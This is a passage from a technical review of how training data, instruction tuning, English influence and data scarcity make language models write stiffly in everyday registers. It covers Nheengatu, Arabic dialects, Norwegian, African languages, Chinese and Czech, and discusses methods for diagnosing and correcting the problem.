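The earlier version had seen no transcribed speech in training, and its score of 23 is the lowest of the three. That is still well above the 9 that a system would get on a similar speech test by copying out the Portuguese.

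The low score alone is weak evidence of a register problem, because the three test sets differ in difficulty. The dictionary sentences resemble sentences in the training data. The speech comes in turns of about four words, and many of these turns make sense only in context. For example, the system translated *asu* ("I went") as "I go", and one wrong word greatly lowers the score of such a short turn.

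The change is better evidence, because the speech score from Portuguese into Nheengatu doubled while the written scores hardly moved, and the speakers in the test were not in the training data. From Nheengatu into Portuguese, the speech score rose from 22.8 to 49.8.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of adding speech. Only 1,156 of the 3,408 new pairs were speech, and the rest were dictionary examples and schoolbooks from two dialect areas that the earlier data did not cover. Carraro and colleagues did not train a version with the speech pairs alone. The speech scores also come from single training runs, while the constitution and dictionary scores are averages of three runs of a slightly different setup.

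Spelling could also account for part of the gain. The transcribers marked accents differently from all four written traditions in the corpus. If the new training transcripts follow the same conventions as the test, the system may have learned the transcribers' spelling along with the grammar and vocabulary of speech.

A cleaner experiment would add 1,156 speech pairs to one version and 1,156 written pairs to another, then convert all output to one spelling before scoring. Speakers should also judge the translations. Carraro and colleagues plan such an evaluation but have not yet reported it.

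In a side experiment, the team put a label in front of conversational sentences during training, which raised the speech score by 2.3 points. When they left the label out at test time, the score fell to 26. The system could translate conversation but did so only when the input was labeled as conversation, so a test should include some prompts that name the register and some that do not.

### Spoken varieties of Arabic

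Arabic has the most tests of everyday varieties, and in these tests the best models understand the spoken varieties much better than they write them. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, May 2026) collects 3,471 short dialogues about daily life in 13 countries, each in both standard Arabic and the country's spoken variety.

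To test understanding, they had models choose the most culturally fitting of three replies, so guessing would score 33%. To test writing, they had models continue the dialogue in a given variety and ran the language identifier GlotLID on the result:

| Model | Right choice, standard | Right choice, spoken | Reply labelled as the right variety, standard | Reply labelled as the right variety, spoken |
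|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 95% | 72% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 94% | 76% | 51% |
| Hala-9B | 78% | 73% | 87% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 61% | 78% | 16% |
| ALLaM-7B | 42% | 40% | 83% | 36% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, chose replies as well in spoken Arabic as in standard Arabic. The smaller models scored two to six points lower in spoken Arabic. The models also ranked differently on understanding than on writing. ALLaM did little better than guessing when it had to choose a reply, but its own replies were given the right spoken Arabic label far more often than Hala's.

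The 45% for GPT-5 is probably too low. The language identifier GlotLID failed to recognise more than a quarter of GPT-5's standard Arabic replies, and a reply counts as wrong if GlotLID labels it as a neighbouring country's variety. But GlotLID labelled every model's replies, so the gap between GPT-5's 45% and Hala's 2% must be mostly real.

A separate translation task supports this. Al Kautsar and colleagues scored translations automatically on a scale from 0 for standard Arabic to 1 for strongly dialectal text. Native speakers' translations into the spoken varieties averaged 0.61, as did GPT-5's. Hala's averaged 0.06, which is almost pure standard Arabic, even though the prompt asked for dialect.

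The dialogues may be easier than real chats. Native speakers revised a GPT model's drafts to produce standard Arabic versions, then translated those versions. Al Kautsar and colleagues acknowledge that some translations still show the influence of the standard wording.

More recent work also finds that models fall back on standard Arabic. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (November 2026) compares 16 models that translated English into 16 spoken varieties. Most did well in standard Arabic, but several kept writing it even when prompted for a dialect. Prompts written for a specific dialect usually helped a great deal, so part of the problem is that models don't use the dialect by default, rather than that they can't write it. Automatic scores also undervalued good dialect translations, because a word can have several acceptable spellings and the reference translation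 has only one.

The mistakes are often a matter of tone. *Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, August 2026) tested four models on 31 expert-written prompts about Saudi usage. Ambiguous framing, which includes blurring the register or social meaning of a phrase, made up 37.3% of the errors, while false statements made up only 11.2%. These percentages are rough because the test used so few prompts.

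*Mizan* (2026), which presents a test of Iraqi Arabic, reports that dialect can cause a model to refuse requests it should have answered. Tests that translate multiple-choice questions from standard Arabic into dialect would not reveal this fault.

Most of these tests vary the dialect but not the register. AL-QASIDA is an exception. Its sentences are in the Arabic varieties of eight countries and come from encyclopedia text, everyday phrases, tweets and song lyrics. A tester could therefore check whether a model that answers an encyclopedia sentence in good Egyptian Arabic does the same for a tweet. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (July 2026) describes AL-QASIDA in detail.

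The gap is wider for audio. *Arab Voices* (January 2026) reports the word error rates of 14 speech recognition models. The lowest rate from any model was 10% for standard Arabic, 29% for one Yemeni variety and 71% for Mesopotamian Arabic, which is spoken in Iraq. Recording quality and variant spellings could explain some of the difference, so these error rates don't directly measure how well language models handle written dialect.

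### Comparing a model's writing with people's

Grammatical features offer a way to measure how conversational a model's own writing is. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, published in May, compared seven open instruction-tuned models with people in five English registers:

| Register | Human texts |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Transcripts of everyday British speech |
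| News | BBC articles |
| Academic prose | Introductions to computational linguistics papers |
| Instructions | wikiHow articles |
| Fiction | Stories from an online writing forum |

The team tested two Llama, two Qwen and two Gemma models, along with Apertus 70B, a fully open Swiss model. Each prompt described the situation of a real text, such as the speakers and topic of a recorded conversation, without quoting it. The team used samples of 600 texts per register, cut each text to about 400 tokens, and counted 67 grammatical features in each, including pronouns, questions, contractions and nominalisations.

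A text then becomes a list of 67 numbers, and the similarity of two texts is a value between 0 and 1. To compare a model with people, the team used a distance called maximum mean discrepancy. In its squared form it is:

distance = average similarity of two human texts + average similarity of two model texts − 2 × average similarity of a human text and a model text

Suppose these averages are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.40. The distance is 0.50 + 0.60 − 0.80 = 0.30. If the model wrote exactly as people do, all three averages would be equal and the distance would be zero. Because the formula uses whole collections of texts, it also detects a model that matches people on average but writes every text the same way.

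Two random samples of human texts were at most about 0.0025 apart. Every model's texts were further than that from human texts in every register, by a much larger margin in conversation than in wikiHow instructions. Model size did not determine the ranking. The Qwen models came closest to human texts in conversation, news and fiction, and Apertus came closest in academic prose and instructions. Rewording the conversation prompts did not change the ranking, and showing the models up to three human examples usually helped only a little.

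The distance doesn't show how the texts differ, so Nieth and colleagues also used a scale that Biber developed in 1988. Features such as *I*, *you*, contractions and questions raise a text's score, marking it as more "involved", while nouns and long words lower it, marking it as more "informational". In conversation, all seven models were less involved than people. They used longer words than people in every register and more nominalisations in almost every one.

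One would expect this pattern from models that had learned mostly from edited prose, but instruction tuning could also produce it. In languages other than English, the influence of English could be another cause, since *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) finds traces of translation in model text, especially outside English.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models. The human texts are transcripts, which include every hesitation and false start, while the models wrote dialogue, and human playwrights also leave out most hesitations. A fairer test would have people write dialogues from the same prompts, or compare the models' chat messages with people's.

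The feature counts are only stable in texts of about 400 tokens or more, so a tester would have to join many chat messages by the same writer before counting. Many languages also have no software that can recognise 67 grammatical features, but a tester could still count a few informative forms, such as second-person verb endings. Feature counts also cannot show whether a text makes sense, because a nonsensical text can have the right number of questions and pronouns.

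A related method starts from people's own writing. *Voice Under Revision* (April 2026) measures how personal stories change when models rewrite them. The originals had an average perplexity of 22.8 under GPT-2, a small older model. Rewriting by GPT-5.4 reduced it to 17.7, by Claude Sonnet to 20.7 and by Gemini 3.1 Pro to 21.8. The stories became more predictable, which fits a drift towards a common style. But clearer stories are often more predictable too, so lower perplexity doesn't prove that rewriting made the stories more formal.

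### Blind judgement by native speakers

Only people who speak a language can judge whether a message sounds like something a friend would send. In a blind test, these raters read messages from people and from the model in random order. The people and the model should answer the same prompts, or the raters could recognise the model by its subject matter.

In the simplest design, a rater sees one human message and one model message and picks the one they think is human. A rater who guesses would be right about half the time. If a rater is right in 65 of 100 pairs, the 95% interval is about 55 to 74%, so the model's messages are recognisable. If a rater is right in 13 of 20 pairs, also 65%, the interval is 43 to 82%, so the rater could have been guessing.

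Ratings on a scale give more detail. In *The Invisible Gap* (November 2026), Sharma, Meesala and colleagues had four models turn English chat exchanges into Hindi, Telugu and Kannada in Latin letters. Many speakers type this way. The study cites a collection of patients' WhatsApp messages in which 83% of the Hindi and 73% of the Telugu messages were romanised.

Native speakers gave GPT-5.5 an average of 10.73 points out of 12 and Claude Opus 4.8 an average of 9.30. Naturalness accounted for 0.44 points of the gap and appropriate register for 0.21. The two models scored almost the same on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, with 0.790 for GPT-5.5 and 0.786 for Claude Opus 4.8.

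The ranking of the two models is tentative. Each language had only one rater, and Sharma and colleagues do not describe the ratings as blind. The raters also received a reference score from Claude Opus 4.8. They read 72 responses, many chosen because something seemed to have gone wrong, whereas the automatic averages cover all the responses. Both models are also older than those in Xia's diagnosis test.

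The evidence that the automatic measure fails is much stronger. Another model, Qwen3.5-35B, sometimes returned the English text unchanged, and those copies scored a perfect 1.0. Its actual romanised Telugu averaged 0.67, so a tester who relied on this measure would have preferred the copies.

Language models can replace human raters only with great caution. In Al Kautsar and colleagues' translation task, GPT-5 judged the dialect translations and gave its own 4.53 out of 5, compared with 3.86 for those by native speakers. It also scored Gemini 2.5 Pro's translations higher than the native speakers', at 4.19, so a preference for its own style can't be the whole explanation. The speakers had instructions to avoid literal translation, and GPT-5 may have marked them down for it.

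Bashkir speakers and model judges even disagreed about which system was better. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (October 2026), three native speakers rated 100 generated texts. For quality of language, they gave YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B 3.82 out of 5 and a small GPT-2 model 2.33. The model judges put GPT-2 slightly ahead, at 2.66 against 2.56. Training a judge on people's ratings helps, but *MENLO* (September 2025), which covers 47 languages, still found a gap between trained judges and human raters.

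Human raters can be biased toward the written variety of a diglossic language, because people learn at school that it is the correct one. A rater who is asked whether a message is good Arabic may therefore mark down the everyday forms that the test is meant to measure. It is safer to ask whether the rater would send the message to a friend, and to ask about mistakes separately. Several raters should read each message, and the report should include how often they agreed.

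## Separating the effect of web text from other causes

Suppose native speakers agree that the messages a model drafts for users to send to friends read like press releases. A news-heavy web corpus could be the cause, but so could instruction tuning, the influence of English or a shortage of text in the language. Each cause needs a different remedy, so a builder who collects chat messages for a corpus could spend a year on the wrong one.

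### Models trained on one register

Myntti and colleagues trained English models that differed only in their training text. Each had 1.71 billion parameters and trained on up to 100 billion tokens from HPLT 2.0. Twelve models trained on a single class of text, five on mixtures of classes and one on a random sample of the whole corpus. The team used the uncleaned version of the corpus because the cleaning rules might have removed some registers more than others.

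They then tested the models on nine English benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. These are some of the average scores:

| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mixture of how-to, informational how-to, description and opinion | 47.5% |
| That mixture plus narrative | 47.2% |
| That mixture plus narrative and discussion | 46.4% |
| Random sample of the corpus | 45.7% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
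| Narrative | 44.1% |
| Interactive discussion | 43.1% |
| Spoken | 42.2% |
| News reports | 41.8% |
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

Guessing would score about 31%, so the news model's margin over guessing is roughly three-quarters of that of the model trained on a random sample. News ranked ninth among the twelve single classes. The narrative model, whose text also included blogs, beat the news model by more than two points on average, but the news model did better on MMLU and on the harder of two sets of science questions. Myntti and colleagues suggest that it did better on these tests because news covers politics, business and science.

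When model size and the amount of text were held constant, the choice of register clearly changed what the models learned. But each model was trained only once, so differences of less than a point may be due to chance. The spoken class also had too little text for a full run, so its model was trained on the same text about three times.

None of the benchmarks involves writing a message, so the experiment does not show that news makes a model write stiffly. Discussion and spoken text, the classes closest to conversation, scored only slightly higher than news. Adding discussion to the best mixtures lowered the average score, partly because it left less room for the other classes. Someone who relied on these scores to build a corpus would therefore remove forum threads. Scores on Social IQa, the benchmark closest to everyday life, barely changed with training, and no model gained more than about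 three points.

A tester could use the same models to answer the question about style. They could give the news model and the discussion model the same chats to continue, then count the questions, pronouns and contractions in what each model writes.

### Newspapers in Norwegian

In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) first trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a varied dataset of 40 billion words, mostly Norwegian. They then made nine copies and trained each on about 40 billion more tokens from a different selection of copyrighted books and newspapers. Newspapers raised the total score by 6.37%, while fiction lowered it by 1.40%.

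The total adds up nine skills, and the gain from newspapers came from only a few of them:

| Skill | Before | After newspapers | After fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian language | 38.3 | 58.2 | 41.2 |
| Translation | 41.6 | 52.9 | 37.3 |
| Sentiment analysis | 69.5 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Variation and readability | 59.7 | 60.9 | 64.3 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | 41.6 | 39.7 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 39.9 | 37.8 | 41.4 |
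| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 35.3 | 33.7 |
| Summarisation | 32.5 | 29.3 | 28.4 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 48.0 | 48.0 |

Without the first two rows, the total falls from 334 to 329 after training on newspapers. The Norwegian language tests cover comma placement, grammar correction and idioms, and carefully edited newspapers are good training for at least the first two. Myntti's benchmarks include no similar tests. On commonsense questions, which both teams used, training on newspapers did not help in Norwegian either. The two studies therefore disagree less than their main results suggest.

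The English model trained only on news, while the Norwegian model had already trained on varied text, including 3.3 billion words from other newspapers. News may help as a supplement even if it is a poor sole source. Some of the improvement may also come from training longer, because the "before" model did not get the extra training. However, the model given fiction got the same amount of extra training, and its total fell.

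"Variation and readability" is the only measure in either study that comes close to measuring style. It combines how little a model's text repeats itself with the length of its sentences and words. Fiction improved this measure the most, by 7.8% compared with 2.0% for newspapers, even though it had the worst effect on the total. Dialogue in novels might explain this, but de la Rosa and colleagues did not test that.

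### From religious text to news in African languages

Translation experiments with African languages show more directly how training on text in the wrong register affects a model. In *A Few Thousand Translations Go A Long Way!*, Adelani, Alabi and colleagues (2022) worked with 16 languages whose translated text is mostly religious, from the Bible or the Jehovah's Witnesses. They trained M2M-100, an existing translation model, on this text alone and tested it on both religious text and news. Their main measure, BLEU, counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human one.

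| Translation into | Religious sentence pairs | Drop in BLEU from religious text to news |
|---|---|---|
| Ghomálá' | 8,000 | 95.5% |
| Bambara | 28,000 | 93.5% |
| Luo | 31,000 | 93.5% |
| Tswana | 870,000 | 71% |
| Swahili | 872,000 | 69% |
| Zulu | 667,000 | 67% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 23,000 | 59% |

More religious text reduced the drop but did not come close to removing it. Nigerian Pidgin did best despite having little text, probably because it is so similar to English. Some of the drop would occur with any training text, since Bible verses repeat many phrases and are easier to translate after a model has trained on thousands of other verses.

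The mistakes are better evidence of a register problem. In a Luganda sentence about the world's first novel, the model trained on religious text rendered the novel as a "scroll" and the world as "all the earth". In a Bambara sentence about a political transition that rests on three pillars, it rendered the pillars as "grasshoppers". After further training that included news, the model wrote "book" and "pillars".

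Adelani and colleagues varied the amount of news data in three languages. In those languages, 2,500 news sentence pairs were enough for a pretrained model to beat a model trained from scratch on far more religious text plus news. Because only one of the models was pretrained, the comparison does not show how much of the loss the 2,500 pairs repaired.

Their other results compare the effects of register and amount more fairly. M2M-100 trained on news alone, usually 2,000 to 7,000 pairs, averaged 15.4 BLEU on news. Mixing in the religious text, often hundreds of thousands of pairs, gave 15.2. Training on the mixture and then on news again gave 16.7. On average, adding a large amount of text in the wrong register helped little, though it did help some languages, such as Tswana, which rose from 24.7 to 31.9. Adelani (2022), in *Natural Language Processing for African Languages*, later extended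 the work to 21 languages and again recommended a small amount of good text in the target register.

After training on news, M2M-100's Igbo score also rose from 2.8 to 19.9 on Wikipedia text and from 1.0 to 10.3 on religious text. The model had seen little good Igbo before, so it learned the language as well as the register from the news pairs. Improvement in every register suggests this kind of general shortage of text. Translation into Nheengatu, by contrast, improved noticeably only for speech, which suggests that the model lacked that register in particular.

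### What instruction tuning changes

A base model and its instruction-tuned version have the same pretraining corpus, so later training or the prompt must explain any difference in how they write. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, used this comparison to study English. They gave six models roughly the first 500 words of about 12,000 texts, from podcast transcripts to academic papers, and had them write the next 500 words of each. They counted Biber's grammatical features in the models' continuations and in the real ones.

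The base versions of Llama 3 used most linguistic features at close to human rates. The tuned versions and GPT-4o used participial clauses, as in *leaning on the counter, she waits*, two to five times as often as people, and nominalisations one and a half to two times as often. They did this even when the text opened with informal speech. The word "tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's texts. Larger models did not match human rates more closely than smaller ones.

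Reinhart and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning, rather than the choice of pretraining text, causes the difference. The evidence for English is strong, but the base models were given 500 words in the right register to continue, and a few conversational words are usually enough to make a model write conversationally. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what a base model writes after a short, neutral opening, and none about languages whose corpora hardly contain the everyday forms.

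Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used a similar design in English and Czech. They measured how far each model's continuations shifted on several scales of style, such as involved versus informational. They divided each average shift by the standard error of the difference between the two halves of the human texts, then combined the results into one distance. For example, results of 30 and 40 on two scales give a distance of √(30² + 40²) = 50.

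In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human writing, about as close as two halves of the same human text are to each other. The tuned version failed completely on some texts. An older base model, davinci-002, also did well. GPT-3.5's chat and text-completion modes differed mainly in fiction and wrote press and academic text in much the same way. A test that uses only formal texts could therefore miss the effect of tuning, although the completion mode had also had some tuning and is not a true base model.

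The shifts were much larger in Czech. The best model in Czech, Claude 3 Opus, had a distance of almost 40, and the worst models in English were only slightly higher. Part of this gap may come from the measure, which combines eight scales in Czech and six in English. The distance also depends on the standard error, which shrinks as the number of texts grows, so four times as many texts would double the distance. The two distances are comparable only if the samples are of similar size.

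The Czech results also can't show how much of the shift comes from tuning, because Milička and colleagues found no base model that wrote usable Czech. Davinci-002 and Llama 3.1 repeated themselves or switched to English. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and some newer base models may write Czech well enough to repeat the test.

The Norwegian study compared tuned and untuned versions of the same models. After De la Rosa and colleagues tuned four models on almost 5,000 Norwegian instructions, all four scored slightly lower on variation and readability, by 0.8 to 1.6 points, although their total scores rose. Tuning also halved the difference in total score between the models trained from scratch with and without copyrighted text, so an effect of the corpus can look smaller in a finished chatbot than in its base model.

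A system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company puts before a user's message, can also have a large effect. When Milička and colleagues replaced a short system prompt with the long one written for ChatGPT, GPT-3.5's style shifted so much that it resembled GPT-4's more than the style GPT-3.5 had used with the short prompt.

A tuned model's formal writing can easily pass for news. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found 50% fewer pronouns and 14% more nouns in essays written with language models than in essays people wrote themselves. A news-heavy corpus would also reduce pronouns and increase nouns, so these counts can't distinguish its effect from that of tuning. Rarer features may work better. In *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025) found systematic grammatical differences between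 real New York Times articles and imitations by six models. Frequent participial clauses and words like "tapestry" probably owe more to tuning than to newspapers, while the subjunctive of reported speech in a German text message would point to newspapers.

### English influence

In *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024) measured how far models' English, French and Chinese differ from what native speakers write. They asked tuned models to describe 3,722 topics and compared the descriptions with the Wikipedia entries on the same topics, which people had written separately in each language.

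Their lexical measure compares how often each word occurs in the two sets of texts. Let *P* be the word frequencies in the human texts, *Q* those in the model's texts, and *M* the average of the two. The measure, called Jensen–Shannon divergence, is:

divergence = ½ × (distance from *P* to *M*) + ½ × (distance from *Q* to *M*)

The distance here is Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each word, it multiplies the word's frequency in the first set by the logarithm of that frequency divided by the word's frequency in the second set, and then it adds up the results. Suppose a language has only two words, a casual and a formal one for "now". People use each half the time, and the model uses the formal one 80% of the time. *M* is then 65% formal and 35% casual, and with base-2 logarithms the two distances are 0.068 and 0.078. The divergence is their average, 0.073, or 7.3%. It would be zero if the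 frequencies matched and 100% if the two sets had no words in common.

The syntactic measure compares sentence structures. A parser links each word to the word it depends on, and each word is first labelled with its part of speech. In two rounds, the method expands each word's label with the labels of the words linked to it. In *She reads books*, the label of "reads" starts as "verb" and becomes "verb linked to a pronoun and a noun" after the first round. Two sentences are similar if many of their labels match. Guo and colleagues use maximum mean discrepancy, as Nieth and colleagues did, to turn these similarities into a distance between the human and the model texts.

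These are the lexical results for three of the six models, where lower means more natural:

| Texts compared with human texts | English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other human texts | 23.1% | 24.3% | 25.9% |
| Mistral-v0.3 7B | 23.3% | 28.7% | 39.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 25.3% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.8% | 31.5% | 33.3% |

Llama 3.1 was 3.7 points above the human figure in English, where English influence can't be the reason, and about 7 points above it in French and Chinese. As a rough estimate, half of its excess in French and Chinese needs an explanation specific to those languages, which could be English influence or a lack of French and Chinese text. In syntax, every model was far from human writing in all three languages, with distances of 10 to 24%, compared with about 3% for human texts. These percentages aren't comparable between languages, because the parser describes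 some languages in more detail than others.

Direct evidence of English influence comes from structures that are common in English but rare in Chinese. Guo and colleagues counted them in equal samples of 40,000 word sequences:

| Structure | Human English | Human Chinese | Llama 3.1's Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective, "and", adjective | 37 | 4 | 22 |
| Pronoun, auxiliary, verb, as in *he was named* | 175 | 10 | 56 |
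| Preposition, determiner, noun, preposition, as in *at the end of* | 300 | 3 | 22 |

In each row, the model's Chinese lies between human Chinese and human English. The researchers chose these structures as examples, so the table can't show how widespread the influence of English is. In their wider comparison of sentence structures, Llama 3.1's Chinese was closer to human English than to human Chinese.

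A sentence can show both English influence and stiffness. In one example, a model ended a school essay about a table-tennis contest with a literal Chinese version of "the winner was announced", which is grammatical but sounds too formal. A tester who saw only that sentence might attribute its formality to newspaper text in the training data.

A training experiment supports the idea that traces of translation are part of the problem. Researchers translated Chinese answers written by people into English and back, then trained models to prefer the originals. On question answering, Llama 3.1's syntactic distance fell from 12.2% to 9.4%, while its word frequencies hardly changed. On essays, the same training had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 when the model had produced the back-translations itself.

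Prompting in Chinese rather than English also made the Chinese output more natural in every model, but prompting in French had mixed results. More native text may not be enough to make output natural either. Qwen's Chinese was less natural than Llama's, although Qwen's Chinese developers probably had more Chinese text. Guo and colleagues suspect that synthetic text in Qwen's pretraining data is the cause.

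All these models were instruction-tuned, and the texts were all encyclopedia-style descriptions, so the study does not measure English influence in conversation. Its results are consistent with the traces of translation that *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* later found.

### Too little text

A shortage of text would affect every register, but unequally, because it affects the rarest forms first. In 2024 Tyler Chang and colleagues released Goldfish, a set of small models for 350 languages, each trained on one language. In 98 of 204 languages, the Goldfish models predicted test sentences better than multilingual models over ten times their size, although they were much worse at reasoning. A large multilingual model can therefore be weak in a small language even if it was trained on an enormous amount of text overall.

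Goldfish can also help test for a shortage of text, because it has several models for many languages, each trained on a different amount of text, from 5 megabytes to 1 gigabyte. A tester can measure each model's perplexity on news and on chat messages. If both keep falling as the training text grows, more text of the same kind should help. If perplexity keeps falling on news but levels off on chat messages, the corpus probably lacks the everyday register.

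An older comparison in Basque held the amount of text roughly constant. In *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?* (2022), Mikel Artetxe and colleagues built a corpus called EusCrawl by scraping selected sites with a program written for each. According to *Latxa* (2024), which presents a later Basque model, these were 33 newswire sites. In a manual audit, EusCrawl was cleaner than two general web crawls of similar size, but models trained on it were no better at understanding Basque. Artetxe and colleagues found evidence that the amount and range of text mattered more than its quality.

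EusCrawl's cleaner text may have helped about as much as its narrower coverage hurt. The study can't confirm this, because it did not compare a clean, narrow corpus with a clean, broad one. It also tested only understanding, and a narrow corpus might harm a model's writing more than its understanding.

In the Norwegian study, de la Rosa and colleagues trained models on the same Norwegian dataset, and the total score rose from 414 to 480 when they started from Mistral, a model trained mainly on English, instead of from scratch. Adding the copyrighted books and newspapers gained the Mistral-based model only 3 points, compared with 28 for the model trained from scratch. But starting from Mistral raised variation and readability by less than a point. English text can make up for a shortage of Norwegian on knowledge and reasoning tests without making the Norwegian much more varied.

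### Which comparison to run

The cheapest comparisons come first, since they may make the others unnecessary:

1. **Change the prompt.** Ask for the message in the target language, name the register and remove any system prompt. If the stiffness disappears, the model can write the register but does not use it by default. If it remains, go on.
2. **Compare the base and tuned versions.** Give both the same openings from real chats and have them continue. If only the tuned version is stiff, instruction tuning is the likely cause. If both are stiff, the cause lies in pretraining. Repeat the test with very short openings, because a long one can hide a base model's tendency to write news.
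3. **Compare the writing with three sets of human texts.** Count the same features in native chats, native news and, where they exist in both languages, English chats. Features typical of native news suggest a news-heavy corpus, and features common only in English suggest English influence. For features that formal writing and English share, such as the Chinese passive, the comparison can't decide.
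4. **Train the base model further in two ways.** Give one copy native conversation and another the same amount of other native text. If only the conversation improves its chats, the register was missing. If both copies improve about equally, the model had too little text.

Several causes can be at work at once, so it helps to put numbers on them. Suppose a tester counts second-person verb endings per 1,000 words in messages to friends. These results are invented:

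| Writer | Endings per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| People | 30 |
| Tuned model | 12 |
| Base model | 22 |
| Base model after more native conversation | 28 |
| Base model after the same amount of other native text | 23 |

The tuned model falls 18 short of people. The base model already falls eight short and tuning adds the other ten, so tuning is the larger cause. Adding conversation to the corpus recovers six of the base model's eight, while adding other text recovers only one, so about five of the eight are due to the missing register rather than to the amount of text. Adding conversation is worthwhile here, but more than half of the total shortfall would remain unless the builder also changed the tuning. Each count should come from several training runs, since a difference of one or two could easily be chance.

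In languages where no base model writes usable text, as Milička and colleagues found for Czech, the second comparison fails, and a tester may have to train a small model to run the fourth. With a closed commercial model, only the first and third are possible. A tester can use them to show that the model's messages resemble newspaper text, but can't tell without the base model whether the resemblance came from the corpus or from tuning.

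## Changing the mix and checking the result

If the tests show that a model lacks the everyday register, a builder can start by giving more weight to the conversational text already in the corpus. This takes almost no time or money, unlike collecting new text, paying speakers or translating from another language. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples changes how the trained model writes without changing the corpus. Any of these methods can introduce a new skew, so the builder has to test both the formal and everyday registers afterwards.

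### Reweighting the existing corpus

Burchell and colleagues labelled the registers in HPLT 2.0 so that users could make informed choices when sampling from it. One choice is to drop some text from a register that is too common. Suppose a corpus is 70% news, 5% forum threads and 25% other text. Keeping only a third of the news shrinks the corpus to 53% of its size, lowers the news share to 44% and raises the forum share to 9%. This works for a language with text to spare. In a small language, losing almost half the corpus could do more harm than the skew did.

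The alternative is to show the model the same conversations several times. The number of passes is:

passes = share of the run × length of the run / unique tokens available

Suppose a training run of 100 billion tokens should be 10% conversation, but only 1.5 billion tokens of conversation exist. The model would have to train on each of them 10 / 1.5 ≈ 6.7 times. With a cap of four passes, conversation could fill at most 4 × 1.5 = 6 billion tokens, or 6% of the run. A shorter run of 60 billion tokens could reach 10% within the same cap, but the model would get less training overall.

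Reweighting also amplifies the text's quirks. If two busy car forums supply most of a language's discussion text, training on that text four times will also reinforce the habits of the forums' regular posters.

Standard benchmark scores may fall too, as they did when Myntti's team added discussion and speech to their best English mixture. But none of those benchmarks tests chatting, and the team acknowledges that its choice of tests disadvantages some registers, such as song lyrics. A small drop may be acceptable if conversation improves, provided the builder sets the limit in advance.

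### Where the four-pass rule comes from

The cap of four comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), in which Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models on parts of the English corpus C4, repeating each part in full. Their largest model, with 8.7 billion parameters, had a loss (the logarithm of perplexity) only 0.5% higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion. Further passes still helped, but the returns fell quickly after about 16.

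Four passes is therefore a point at which repetition still cost almost nothing, and damage doesn't suddenly begin at the fifth. Muennighoff and colleagues also fitted a formula for what repeated text is worth. If *U* is the number of unique tokens and *p* the number of passes:

equivalent fresh tokens = *U* + 15 × *U* × (1 − e^(−(*p* − 1)/15))

For the 1.5 billion tokens of conversation, this gives:

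| Passes | Share of a 100-billion-token run | Tokens seen, billions | Equivalent fresh tokens, billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 6% | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| 6.7 | 10% | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| 16 | 24% | 24.0 | 15.7 |

Going from four passes to 6.7 adds 4 billion training tokens, equivalent to about 3 billion fresh ones. By this estimate, the 10% target is reasonable. But the formula assumes that repetition can become useless but never harmful, and its constant of 15 comes from models trained only on repeated text.

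### What later experiments change

A builder who reweights registers repeats only a small part of the corpus, and the rest is fresh text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 training runs that tested this arrangement. The main experiments mixed between 50 million and 1 billion tokens of repeated German with unrepeated English. The number of passes that gave the lowest loss on German depended on the model and the amount of text, and was at most 15 to 20. Results for French and Swahili were consistent with those for German. The fresh English apparently keeps the model from memorising the German too soon.

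Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, also used mixed text but found that far fewer passes worked best. The best number was five or six for mathematics, four or five for code, and three or four for Wikipedia and medical text. It was lower for text that was harder for the models to predict, with a correlation of −0.94 between the best number of passes and the lowest loss.

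That suggests a risk for conversational text, since casual writing tends to have high perplexity. But neither team tested conversation, and four kinds of text are a small sample to generalise from.

The proportions may explain part of the disagreement. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the unique text equalled 2.5 to 10% of the run, so four passes over it took up 10 to 40% of training. Sedova and colleagues reached the best number of passes for their smallest German set when German made up only 1.9 to 9.5% of the mix. However, Li's team found that the amount of unique text made almost no difference within the range they tested, so the proportions can't explain all of the disagreement. The worked example, with 1.5% unique text and a 10% target, is closer to Li's setup than to the small German sets.

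How many times text can be repeated in training also depends on the type of model. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so a large model takes less computation to train. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, found that small ordinary models could repeat their text about eight times with little damage, while mixture-of-experts models began to perform worse at four. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training, reduced the damage.

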